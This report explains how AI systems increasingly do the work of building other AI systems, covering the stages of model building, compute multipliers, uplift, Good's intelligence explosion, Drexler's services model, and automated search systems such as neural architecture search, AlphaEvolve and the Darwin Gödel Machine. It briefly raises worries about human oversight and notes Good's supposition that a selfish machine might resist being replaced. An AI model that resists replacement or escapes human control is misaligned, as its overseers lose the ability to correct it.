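# AI systems that help build other AI systems: falling costs and human oversight

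## How an AI model is built and what goes into it

According to a long-standing claim, artificial intelligence (AI) systems will do more and more of the work of building other AI systems. This will make capable systems much cheaper to build, and people may then find them hard to understand or control.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced models. Its *Technical primer* of November 2026 reports that AI systems inside AI companies already write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Handing over such work is usually called AI R&D automation, a term that covers everything from a tool that completes a line of code to a system that runs a whole research project. The most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train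 ever better successors without human work.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports two worries from a workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts. People may follow less of the research once AI systems do it, and faster progress may leave less time to notice a problem and react. How serious these problems become depends on what building a model involves and how much of the cost lies in the parts that AI systems can take over.

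### From raw text to a working agent

Most of the systems discussed here are large language models. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, defines these as models trained on large collections of text to generate and interpret text, typically by predicting the next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) covers every stage of building the model of the same name and supplies most of the examples below.

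Building a model starts with data. Microsoft gathered web pages, PDFs, public computer code, books and journals, and took 30 trillion tokens from them for the main training run. Raw web pages include menus, footers and sidebars, and many pages may repeat the same text. Microsoft's software therefore extracts the main text, removes copies and near-copies, filters for quality, and tries to remove any questions that will later be used to test the model. People used to write extraction rules for each site and judge by eye which text to keep. Microsoft's engineers still write some extractors by hand, but for certain difficult sources a language model selects which passages to keep, and it is not allowed to add text.

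The next part is the architecture, the fixed plan of the neural network. A neural network is a long series of calculations whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The architecture determines the number of weights and how the calculations connect them, and training sets their values. MAI-Thinking-1 has 78 layers and close to a trillion weights, but it uses only about 35 billion of them to process a given token. In every second layer, a small switching component sends each token to only 8 of 512 specialised blocks. Researchers used to propose every such feature themselves, write the code for it and choose the sizes, largely from experience.

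The first large training run, which developers call pre-training, turns a network with random weights into one that predicts text. At each step, the training program feeds in a batch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program compares those probabilities with the actual next token. The size of the error is called the loss, which for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves to the next batch. *Understanding AI*, an online introduction, compares the weights to knobs that the training loop turns a little on each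 pass.

Microsoft ran this loop on about 8,000 processors, then added another 3.55 trillion tokens with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code. The human work at this stage was mostly engineering. People wrote the training code, chose settings such as the size of each shift, watched the run for crashes, and looked for the bug when the run failed.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out instructions. Post-training changes that by further adjusting the same weights. One common step is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on many examples of tasks with correct responses. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as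 whether code passes its tests, or from a judgement of quality. Microsoft trained three specialist versions this way (one for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety) and then combined their abilities in a single model.

People used to write the example answers, pick the better of two responses, and build the practice tasks one at a time. Language models now do much of the judging, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". Toner and colleagues describe companies using it on a massive scale for filtering training data, grading solutions and safety training.

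Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way so that different models can be compared. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a well-known benchmark called SWE-bench. It gives a model the code of a real open-source project and a real bug report, and the model has to write a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. Once models come close to full marks, a benchmark is "saturated" and no longer shows which of two good models is better.

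Exams like this work badly during pre-training. Long answers take time and money to generate, and a half-trained model may have the relevant knowledge but fail at the multiple-choice format. Microsoft AI therefore guides its decisions by loss, measured on nearly 40 private collections of text that it kept out of the training data. It combines the results into a single number, in which coding counts for half, science and mathematics for 17.5 per cent each, general knowledge for 10 per cent and multilingual text for 5 per cent. People had to choose these weights, and different weights could make another design look best. The rest of the manual work in testing was writing the questions and marking the answers. Microsoft still commissions worked solutions to hard problems from outside suppliers.

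A finished language model only turns an input into an output. To turn it into an agent, a system that works through a task over many steps, developers add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. If the model outputs a command to run a program, the scaffold runs the program and feeds the result back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. Before scaffolds, a person did this by copying code out of a chat window, running it and pasting the error message back. A scaffold doesn't change the model's weights, but it can make the same model more capable. According to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, better scaffolding consistently raised scores in the institute's cybersecurity tests.

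### Labour, experiments and the final run

All these stages need work from researchers. Toner and colleagues divide this work roughly into two jobs, which overlap in practice. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code for the experiments, keep them running, fix bugs, find ways to speed things up and assemble datasets.

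The other major expense is computation. Developers use training compute to train the model that people end up using, and experiment compute to test research ideas before and between the final training runs. Both can run on the same chips, so at any moment a company that gives more to one has less for the other.

Developers need compute for experiments because nobody can reliably predict which ideas will work. Microsoft AI warns that even when a small test succeeds, the benefit of a new design or dataset often shrinks as the training budget grows. Its researchers therefore use a "scaling ladder", in which they train the modified model at several sizes, starting with 365 million active weights (the weights used to process a given token), and compare its results across those sizes with those of the current design. If the change still helps as the models get larger, it becomes part of the standard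 design that the next idea has to beat.

The computation needed for such tests varies widely. It is roughly proportional to the number of active weights times the number of tokens, and Microsoft runs most of its architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active weight. At 100 tokens per weight, a run at the smallest size needs about 1/80,000 of the computation of the main pre-training run, and a run with 6.1 billion active weights needs about 1/280. Testing a few hundred ideas at several sizes each therefore takes a lot of computation, even though a single test takes little.

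Labour and experiment compute are of little use apart. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas are good, and that someone has to come up with experiments worth running on those chips. Anthropic similarly says that transformative ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, people in the field make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

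### What a better method is worth

To put a number on an improvement, researchers ask how much more the old method would have to spend to get the same result. Microsoft AI sets the calculation out in full. It first trains the current design at several sizes and fits a curve to the losses:

$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + E$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the compute used in the training run, usually measured in arithmetic operations. $E$ is the floor that the loss approaches as $C$ grows but never goes below. $A$ scales the gap between the loss and $E$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly that gap shrinks as compute increases.

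If a run with a new method uses an amount of computation $C'$ and reaches a loss of $L'$, the fitted curve gives the amount the old method would have needed to reach $L'$. Dividing that amount by $C'$ gives the compute multiplier, which Microsoft calls the "efficiency gain". A multiplier of 1.3 means the old method would need 30 per cent more computation to reach the same loss.

A training run's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the compute multipliers that researchers have found so far. If a method has a multiplier of 2, a run that uses 10 units of compute performs as well as a 20-unit run without the method, so its effective compute is 20. If researchers then find a second method with a multiplier of 1.5, and the two gains do not overlap, the same run's effective compute rises to 30. Developers can use the gain to reach the same performance for less money, which is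 one reason why training costs for a given level of performance fall. They can also spend as much as before and get a better model.

A multiplier is less solid than this arithmetic suggests, partly because it depends on whether efficiency is measured by operations or by training time. Microsoft compared its own layout, where only every second layer splits into specialised blocks, with one where every layer does so and all tokens also share one block. Measured by operations, the alternative was slightly better, with an average multiplier of 1.03 and a range from 0.99 on general knowledge to 1.06 on mathematics. Measured by training time on Microsoft's machines, the average was 0.82, which means that the existing layout would have reached the same loss in 18 per cent less time. Any figure for effective compute depends on such choices, and a multiplier measured in small runs may shrink in a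 large one.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Uplift and acceleration are easy to confuse. Uplift is the factor by which AI help speeds up a researcher's own work, while acceleration is the factor by which overall progress in AI capability speeds up.

Uplift is how much an AI model reduces the human hours a task takes. METR, an independent organisation that studies what AI systems can do, shows one way to measure it in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR gave every participant the same task, making a script for further training of a model run faster, and allowed eight hours of active human work. It randomly assigned each participant to one of two Claude models, one older and one newer, then compared how many hours people needed to reach the same result. If people needed eight hours with the older model and four with the newer one, the newer model's uplift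 over the older would be 2. Measuring uplift over no AI help would require a group that worked without AI.

Acceleration concerns the pace of AI development as a whole. Anthropic's safety policy compares how fast overall capabilities are advancing now with the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

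Acceleration is normally smaller than uplift. The main reason, according to Linch (2026) in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, is that AI help speeds up the research work but does not by itself supply more chips or data. For example, a researcher might spend two days preparing an experiment and then wait four days for it to run. If AI help cuts the preparation to half a day, the uplift on that work is 4, but the whole cycle only shortens from six days to four and a half. Anthropic invokes Amdahl's law here, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

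Progress can also accelerate without any uplift. A company that buys twice as many chips for experiments may well progress faster even if its researchers work exactly as before, so a faster pace alone is not evidence that AI systems caused it.

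## What counts as one AI system building another

A claim that AI systems contributed to progress in AI needs to specify which part of the work they did. Writing one line of a new model's code and designing the whole model are both contributions, but very different ones. The first writers on the subject skipped the small contributions and imagined a machine that could do the entire job.

### Good's intelligence explosion

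I. J. Good was a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. The blog post *Good 1964* reprints the central passage, which has five steps:

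1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

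Step 3 is stronger than it looks, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a machine that is better than people at design should be able to improve on their work, including itself. Step 4 also depends on each new machine being a better designer than the last, and on improvements not becoming so hard to find that progress stalls. The passage contains no argument for either assumption. It also starts from a machine that is better than every human at everything, so it doesn't cover a period like the present, in which AI systems do some of the design work and people do the rest.

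Lower cost was part of the idea early on. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the potential of a human baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. Here the machine builds a separate replacement, but Good worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

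To control the machines, Good relied mostly on their own motives. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome could be utopia or human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 Good added that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. The condition in step 5 is awkward because people would have to trust the machine's advice on how to control it before they had it under control. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

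### Drexler's separate services

Half a century later, Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether any machine had to improve itself. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) treats research and development as a collection of tasks that many different AI systems can take over. One system might clean data, another propose network designs and another run the tests. Together they produce better AI systems, some of which then do the same jobs better. The technology improves recursively even though no single system rewrites itself. Drexler calls the end point "comprehensive AI services", a range of services that covers nearly every task, including developing new services.

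People can intervene at more points in this picture than in Good's. Drexler distinguishes taking part in the research from guiding and monitoring it, and argues that guidance and monitoring can happen outside the central research loop, so oversight would not have to slow down basic research. Systems with bounded jobs can also compete with and check one another. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety*, adds that on Drexler's view people might still make the high-level strategic decisions, but thinks Drexler's texts often suggest too much certainty about AI.

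Drexler doesn't claim that the model removes the danger. The services could help someone build a dangerous agent or give more power to people with bad intentions. The model is also partly a recommendation. Drexler called it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive" in the workshop slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). A company could divide the work among limited systems and keep people in charge of the direction, but it could also hand the whole process to one general agent.

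### From tool to recursive self-improvement

The term "AI R&D automation" covers both cases. Toner and colleagues apply it even to AI that helps design chips, if the chips help improve AI. They do not separate helping researchers from replacing them, except in the case of full automation, because real projects mix the two. The difference matters a good deal for human control, so it helps to separate four arrangements.

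A person can use an AI system as a tool, as when an engineer pastes in an error log, gets back a likely cause and decides what to do about it. A person can also delegate a task, choosing what should be done and leaving most of the work to the AI system. One company employee told the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new practice environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. When an AI system runs a whole project, it starts from a research question, chooses and carries out the experiments, and draws the conclusions, and people may see only the result.

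In recursive self-improvement, the builder, meaning the AI system that does the development work, produces a successor that then builds the next generation. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

Many researchers use the term "recursive self-improvement" loosely. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised it, meant an increase in a system's capacity to improve, not just better performance at its tasks. The strictest version is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) requires only that an AI system take part in modifying itself, keep the changes and use the revised version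 from then on. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists software projects that use the term for improving the prompts, tools or memory around a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. A paper with the term in its title may therefore report only a modest improvement.

### Two ways of ranking progress

Toner and colleagues, writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, divide research work into four levels. The lowest is software and hardware engineering, such as writing code, fixing bugs and managing clusters of chips. The second is conducting experiments. The third is ideation, which means proposing experiments and interpreting the results. The highest is strategy and leadership, which means setting the direction and priorities of entire research campaigns. In January 2026 the group knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for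 experiments and none for the upper two levels. Clear evidence of progress at those levels might therefore appear only shortly before AI systems can do everything.

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, proposed five levels of AI self-improvement in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), an AI system at Level 1 carries out upgrades that people designed. At Level 2, it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4, it takes over decisions about what it learns next and how it adapts after release. At Level 5, it can redesign the improvement process itself. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* links the researchers' interest in self-improving AI to the rising cost of developing advanced models.

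The two schemes can rank AI systems in opposite orders because CSET ranks the difficulty of the work, while the Chinese researchers rank how much of the improvement process the AI system controls. A small program that rewrites its own method of finding improvements but works only on short coding exercises could reach the Chinese researchers' Level 5 and still be on CSET's lowest rung. An AI system that follows a human plan to run large experiments for months would be on CSET's second rung but only at Level 1.

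The Chinese researchers also sorted 491 existing papers by level. They placed 75.4 per cent at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, or about 29 papers, at Level 5, the top level. Sustained gains from one generation of models to the next remain an open problem, as The Rundown AI notes, so the Level 5 papers don't show that any AI system has already reached that level.

The scales also disagree about who sets the goals. On CSET's ladder, AI R&D is fully automated only when AI systems also set the direction. At Level 5, by contrast, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests, grant access to resources and veto releases. So neither a rung nor a level is enough to tell how much control people have.

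### Four hard cases

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions for a chip, which programmers once did by hand. Some observers at the CSET workshop saw AI coding help as an equally ordinary advance. But using a compiler is not AI R&D automation, because a compiler is not an AI system. It also isn't a builder, because it only translates a finished design. Even when a compiler compiles its own source code, as many can, the new version contains only the improvements that programmers wrote into it. If an AI system writes a better compiler that speeds up the training of a new model, that counts as automating the engineering part of AI R&D.

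Automatic tuning is a less clear case. A tuning program tries out combinations of training settings and keeps the one with the lowest loss. If a simple search rule picks the combinations, no AI system does the tuning, but if a language model picks them, the developers have delegated a task to an AI system. Neither is recursive self-improvement if the tuning procedure stays the same. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) uses "self-evolution" for a system that changes through a fixed procedure and "recursive self-improvement" for one that also revises the procedure.

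*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) illustrates the distinction with a coding agent that keeps submitting code without testing it. A reminder that applies only to the current submission has no lasting effect, but a permanent instruction to run tests changes the agent's later work. The agent could also change how it selects examples for its own training, so that it learns more from the cases where it forgot to test. The improvement becomes recursive only when the agent revises how it makes such changes.

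A model that grades another model's answers during reinforcement learning does part of the building, even if it writes no code, because its scores shape the other model. This is still delegation if people choose the questions and write the grading instructions, and grading doesn't by itself improve the grader. But if developers use the newly trained model as the next grader, a mistake in one generation's grades can affect the one after it.

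When a model writes most of a company's code, as Claude does at Anthropic, but chooses none of the company's goals, the company is delegating on a very large scale. Der Spiegel (2026) reports two reasons for not calling this genuine recursive self-improvement. People still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, and developers have to check its work because it too often invents something that doesn't work. The second reason is better, because people may set the objectives even at Level 5, so human goals do not rule out recursion. But if the work cannot continue without a person to tell good code from bad, the AI system cannot yet run the process itself.

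### What the "self" refers to

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" refers to. An improvement loop replaces human judgement with an automatic signal, such as a passed test, and a signal that works for one task may be useless for another. Salvaggio attributes many recent gains to training on tasks whose answers a program can check, especially in coding and mathematics. These gains don't show that models are getting better at everything else that research requires.

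Salvaggio also points out that today's AI agents are copies with the same training, and that they converge if they work only from one another's output. In a test that Salvaggio cites, AI agents worked on research questions from human papers that were not yet public. They could handle the engineering, but they didn't take feedback or change course when an approach had clearly failed.

The best reply is that a process can be recursive without a single system that improves itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats recursive improvement as a feedback process that can run through AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers together. The process is recursive if the improvements from one round add to the capacity for further improvement. Good made a similar point in 1962, when he wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether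 there was one machine or several. This kind of research process also takes in new information, unlike the closed loop of the microphone and loudspeaker. For example, when a company trains a small model to test an idea, the resulting loss tells it something new, no matter who or what proposed the idea.

This reply addresses the word "self" but only partly addresses the worry about copies. Experiments can show that an idea is wrong, but they don't guarantee new ones, and copies of one model may all miss the same promising idea. So Salvaggio's objection is weaker for engineering and running experiments than for generating ideas and setting strategy. The objection is also a problem for Drexler, because his separate services check one another poorly if they run on the same weights and share the same blind spots.

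If what improves is a whole research process, people may be working within it, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks anyone who calls such a process autonomous to specify how much people are involved and at which points.

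## Designing systems by automated search

In an automated search for a better AI system, people do most of their work at the start. They decide which designs the search may consider and write the scoring function, the automatic test that defines which designs count as better. Software then repeatedly proposes a design, scores it, keeps it if the score is good enough, and uses the designs it has kept to make the next proposal. This loop can run thousands of times without anyone looking at a single design.

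The cost of such a search is roughly

$$\text{cost} = H + N\,(c_p + c_s)$$

where $H$ is the human work of setting it up, $N$ is the number of designs it tries, $c_p$ is the cost of proposing one design and $c_s$ is the cost of scoring it. When the design is a neural network, $c_s$ usually dominates, because the only sure way to find out how good a network is is to train it.

### A network that designs networks

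Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network, called the controller, to generate designs for other networks. Their main test was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs that a network has to sort into ten categories.

A design is a sequence of choices, and the controller outputs them one at a time, much as a language model outputs tokens. In one version, it chooses the height and width of each layer's filters (small windows that slide across the picture) from 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and the number of filters from 24, 36, 48 or 64. It also chooses which earlier layers feed into each layer. Software then builds the network, trains it from random weights for 50 passes through 45,000 pictures, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The controller receives a higher reward when the accuracy is higher.

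After a batch of $m$ designs, the training program shifts the controller's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_{\theta}\log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the choice at step $t$ of a design, $P$ is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, $R_k$ is the reward of design $k$, and $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_{\theta}\log P$ makes a choice more likely. If a design's reward is above the average, $R_k-b$ is positive and the update makes its choices more likely, and if the reward is below the average, the update makes them less likely. Every choice in a good design gets the same credit, including any that did harm, so it takes many designs to separate the useful choices from the rest.

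Zoph and Le ran 800 graphics processors (GPUs) at once, each training a different network, and the controller generated 12,800 designs. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives the duration as 21 to 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks. At those durations, the search took roughly 270,000 to 540,000 GPU-hours, or 21 to 42 for each design.

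The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures. The closest human design, a version of DenseNet, misclassified 3.74 per cent and ran slightly slower, but another version of DenseNet misclassified only 3.46 per cent. After hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, the search had roughly matched human designers. The process was also only partly automatic. Zoph and Le decided where to put two of the layers that shrink the picture, and they tuned the best network's training settings in a separate search. They then widened every layer by 40 filters, which cut the error from 4.47 to 3.65 per cent.

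The search did better on language. The controller designed a recurrent cell, the small calculation that language models of the time repeated for every word to carry information forward. Researchers compared such models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The best cell reached a perplexity of 62.4 on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. The controller could try only 15,000 of about 60 million billion possible cells.

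The winning cell shared many features with the LSTM, a cell that people designed in the 1990s. That isn't surprising, because the controller could only combine operations from a short list that people had supplied.

### Scoring a design without training it fully

The original search trained each network fully, recorded its accuracy and discarded the trained weights. Pham and colleagues, who included Zoph and Le, reduced this waste with Efficient Neural Architecture Search (ENAS), which builds one large network that contains every permitted design as a path through it. Designs that use the same component in the same place share its weights, so each new design starts with weights that earlier designs have trained.

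Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the controller stays fixed and proposes designs while the program trains the shared weights on a full pass through the data. In the second, the weights stay fixed and the controller learns from how well its designs do on held-out examples, typically over 2,000 steps. At the end, the program samples several designs, picks the one that scores best on a small batch, and trains only that one from scratch.

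ENAS ran on a single consumer GPU. The table gives the CIFAR-10 error rates that Pham and colleagues list. The last column gives the rates with extra training techniques such as CutOut, which blanks out part of each training image so that the network can't rely on one detail.

| Source of the design | Hardware and time for the search | Test error | Test error with extra techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
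| People (DenseNet) | – | 3.46% | 2.56% |
| Zoph and Le's first search | 800 GPUs, 21–28 days | 3.65% | – |
| A later search by Zoph and others | 450 GPUs, 3–4 days | 3.41% | 2.65% |
| ENAS | 1 GPU, 11.5 hours | 3.54% | 2.89% |

Pham and colleagues estimated that ENAS reduced GPU-hours more than a thousandfold. On Penn Treebank, it took about ten hours to find a cell with a perplexity of 55.8, better than the one the original search had found. On images, ENAS did slightly worse than the later search, so the thousandfold figure isn't strictly a compute multiplier. With the extra techniques, the human design had the lowest error of all. The saving also applies only to experiment compute, and anyone who uses the winning design still has to train it with the full amount of compute.

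Comparing searched designs with random ones helps show how much the search contributed. Pham and colleagues drew designs at random from the set that ENAS searched and trained them in the same way. A random image network had an error of 5.86 per cent, against 4.23 per cent for the one ENAS found, and a random language cell had a perplexity of 81.2, against 55.8. But this compares one random design with the best of several proposed by a trained controller. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) cites a harder test, by Li and Talwalkar, in which designs from the leading weight-sharing searches did about as well as those from a random search.

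One likely reason is that shared weights give a poor estimate of a design's quality. They have to serve many designs at once, so no single design performs as well with them as it would with its own weights, and the ranking can be wrong. Zoph and Le's search, which used more computation to train every candidate separately, did beat random search on the language task. Another reason is that people had already limited the search to designs likely to perform well. The random network's error rate of 5.86 per cent was lower than the 6.41 per cent that Zoph and Le list for a 110-layer version of ResNet, a landmark human design, although the training methods differed.

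### Language models as proposers

A language model can propose any change that someone could write as code, so the search no longer needs a fixed list of parts. The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025), a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini language models.

The user has to supply a description of the problem, a starting program that already works, and an evaluator that scores each new version (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*). In each round, the software puts some of the better programs into a prompt, and the Gemini models write modified versions. A fast model produces many ideas, and a stronger one produces fewer but better ones. The evaluator then runs and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into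 the database. The software can keep several populations apart, or keep programs of different lengths and complexity, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve on its own computing, where it found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication. This made one heavily used routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent. The routine therefore took only 4 or 5 per cent of the training time before the change, and even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. Measured by training time, the compute multiplier is about 1.01. AlphaEvolve also sped up another widely used routine, FlashAttention, by up to 32.5 per cent, and found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres that recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing worldwide.

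Those percentages are small, but 0.7 per cent of Google's computers is a large number of machines. The saving in labour was proportionally larger. Google DeepMind reports that optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. AlphaEvolve also helped train the models it runs on, which is a loop of the kind Good imagined, though a very weak one because the gain was only 1 per cent.

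Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published in May, reports wider use of the system a year later. By then, Google regularly used it to help design the next generation of TPUs, its own AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also found new compiler strategies that cut the storage software needs by nearly 9 per cent. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. The software company Schrödinger used it to make training and running its models of molecular forces about four times as fast.

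Klarna's doubling and Gemini's 1 per cent gain are hard to compare, because Google's specialists had already spent years on Gemini's code and a search has more to find in a less polished program. Google also sells AlphaEvolve and chose which results to publish. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced its general release in July.

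Others have built open-source systems of the same kind. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and did well for its cost when using models whose weights anyone can download. A company therefore doesn't need Google's models to run this kind of search.

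Automated search needs a good evaluator, and writing one can be the slowest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that experts spent many months discovering the unstated constraints and the rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. In the formula, $H$ can stay large while everything else gets cheaper. If nobody can write an evaluator, for example because a good result is a matter of judgement, the search can't start. Agents that plan whole research projects have to handle such cases too.

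### Proof or test score

AlphaEvolve works on whatever code its users give it, whereas the Gödel machine would rewrite its own. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and adds a second program that searches for proofs. The machine also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its surroundings, and a utility function such as

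$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

which is the total reward $r$ that the machine can expect between the present moment $t$ and the end of its life $T$.

The proof searcher looks for a rewrite and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, so the proof must also show that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for a better one. Schmidhuber could therefore prove that every accepted rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the machine's resources. A search that takes each small improvement has no such guarantee and can get stuck at a local optimum.

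Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A machine that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement therefore has to pass up improvements it can't prove and, if its time is limited, those whose proofs take too long to find. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, think that requiring proof excludes most useful changes in practice. A new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another, and nobody can derive from axioms which will happen. Their system still rewrites itself, but it judges changes by a benchmark score instead of a proof.

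The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a scaffold that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive. A separate OpenAI model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests one improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code, and the program tests the new version on coding tasks. The model's weights never change. The program discards a new agent only if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code, so many agents in the archive are worse than their parents.

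Higher scores matter when the program chooses which agent to modify next. An agent that solves a fraction $\alpha$ of the tasks and already has $n$ working offspring gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is proportional to $w$. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working offspring, its weight has dropped to 0.05 and the two are nearly level. The search can therefore go back to a mediocre agent that later turns out to lead somewhere.

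After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks in the test, up from 20 per cent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51 per cent of the same tasks. On Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes were sensible and ordinary, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

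Only part of the 30-point gain came from agents getting better at modifying themselves. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every modification, the system still reached 39 per cent on SWE-bench, 11 points below the full run. Some of that difference may be due to spending, since the full run cost about $22,000 and the comparison run about $10,000. Without the archive, the program always modified the latest working agent, and the score reached only 23 per cent.

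Some gains also carried over to other models and tasks better than others. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, replaced the one used in the search, the SWE-bench agent's score rose to 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the starting scaffold. But the Polyglot search had tested its agents with OpenAI's o3-mini, and with either Claude model, the winning scaffold beat the starting one by only a little over 1 percentage point. Most of the Polyglot gains seem to have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini. The best Polyglot agent also scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, so part of its apparent skill was specific to those 50 tasks.

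A run took about two weeks, and most of its cost came from scoring the agents. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Roughly 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code and were tested on all 60 tasks, which comes to more than $14,000. Testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini cost $5, so the cost of a search depends heavily on which test it uses.

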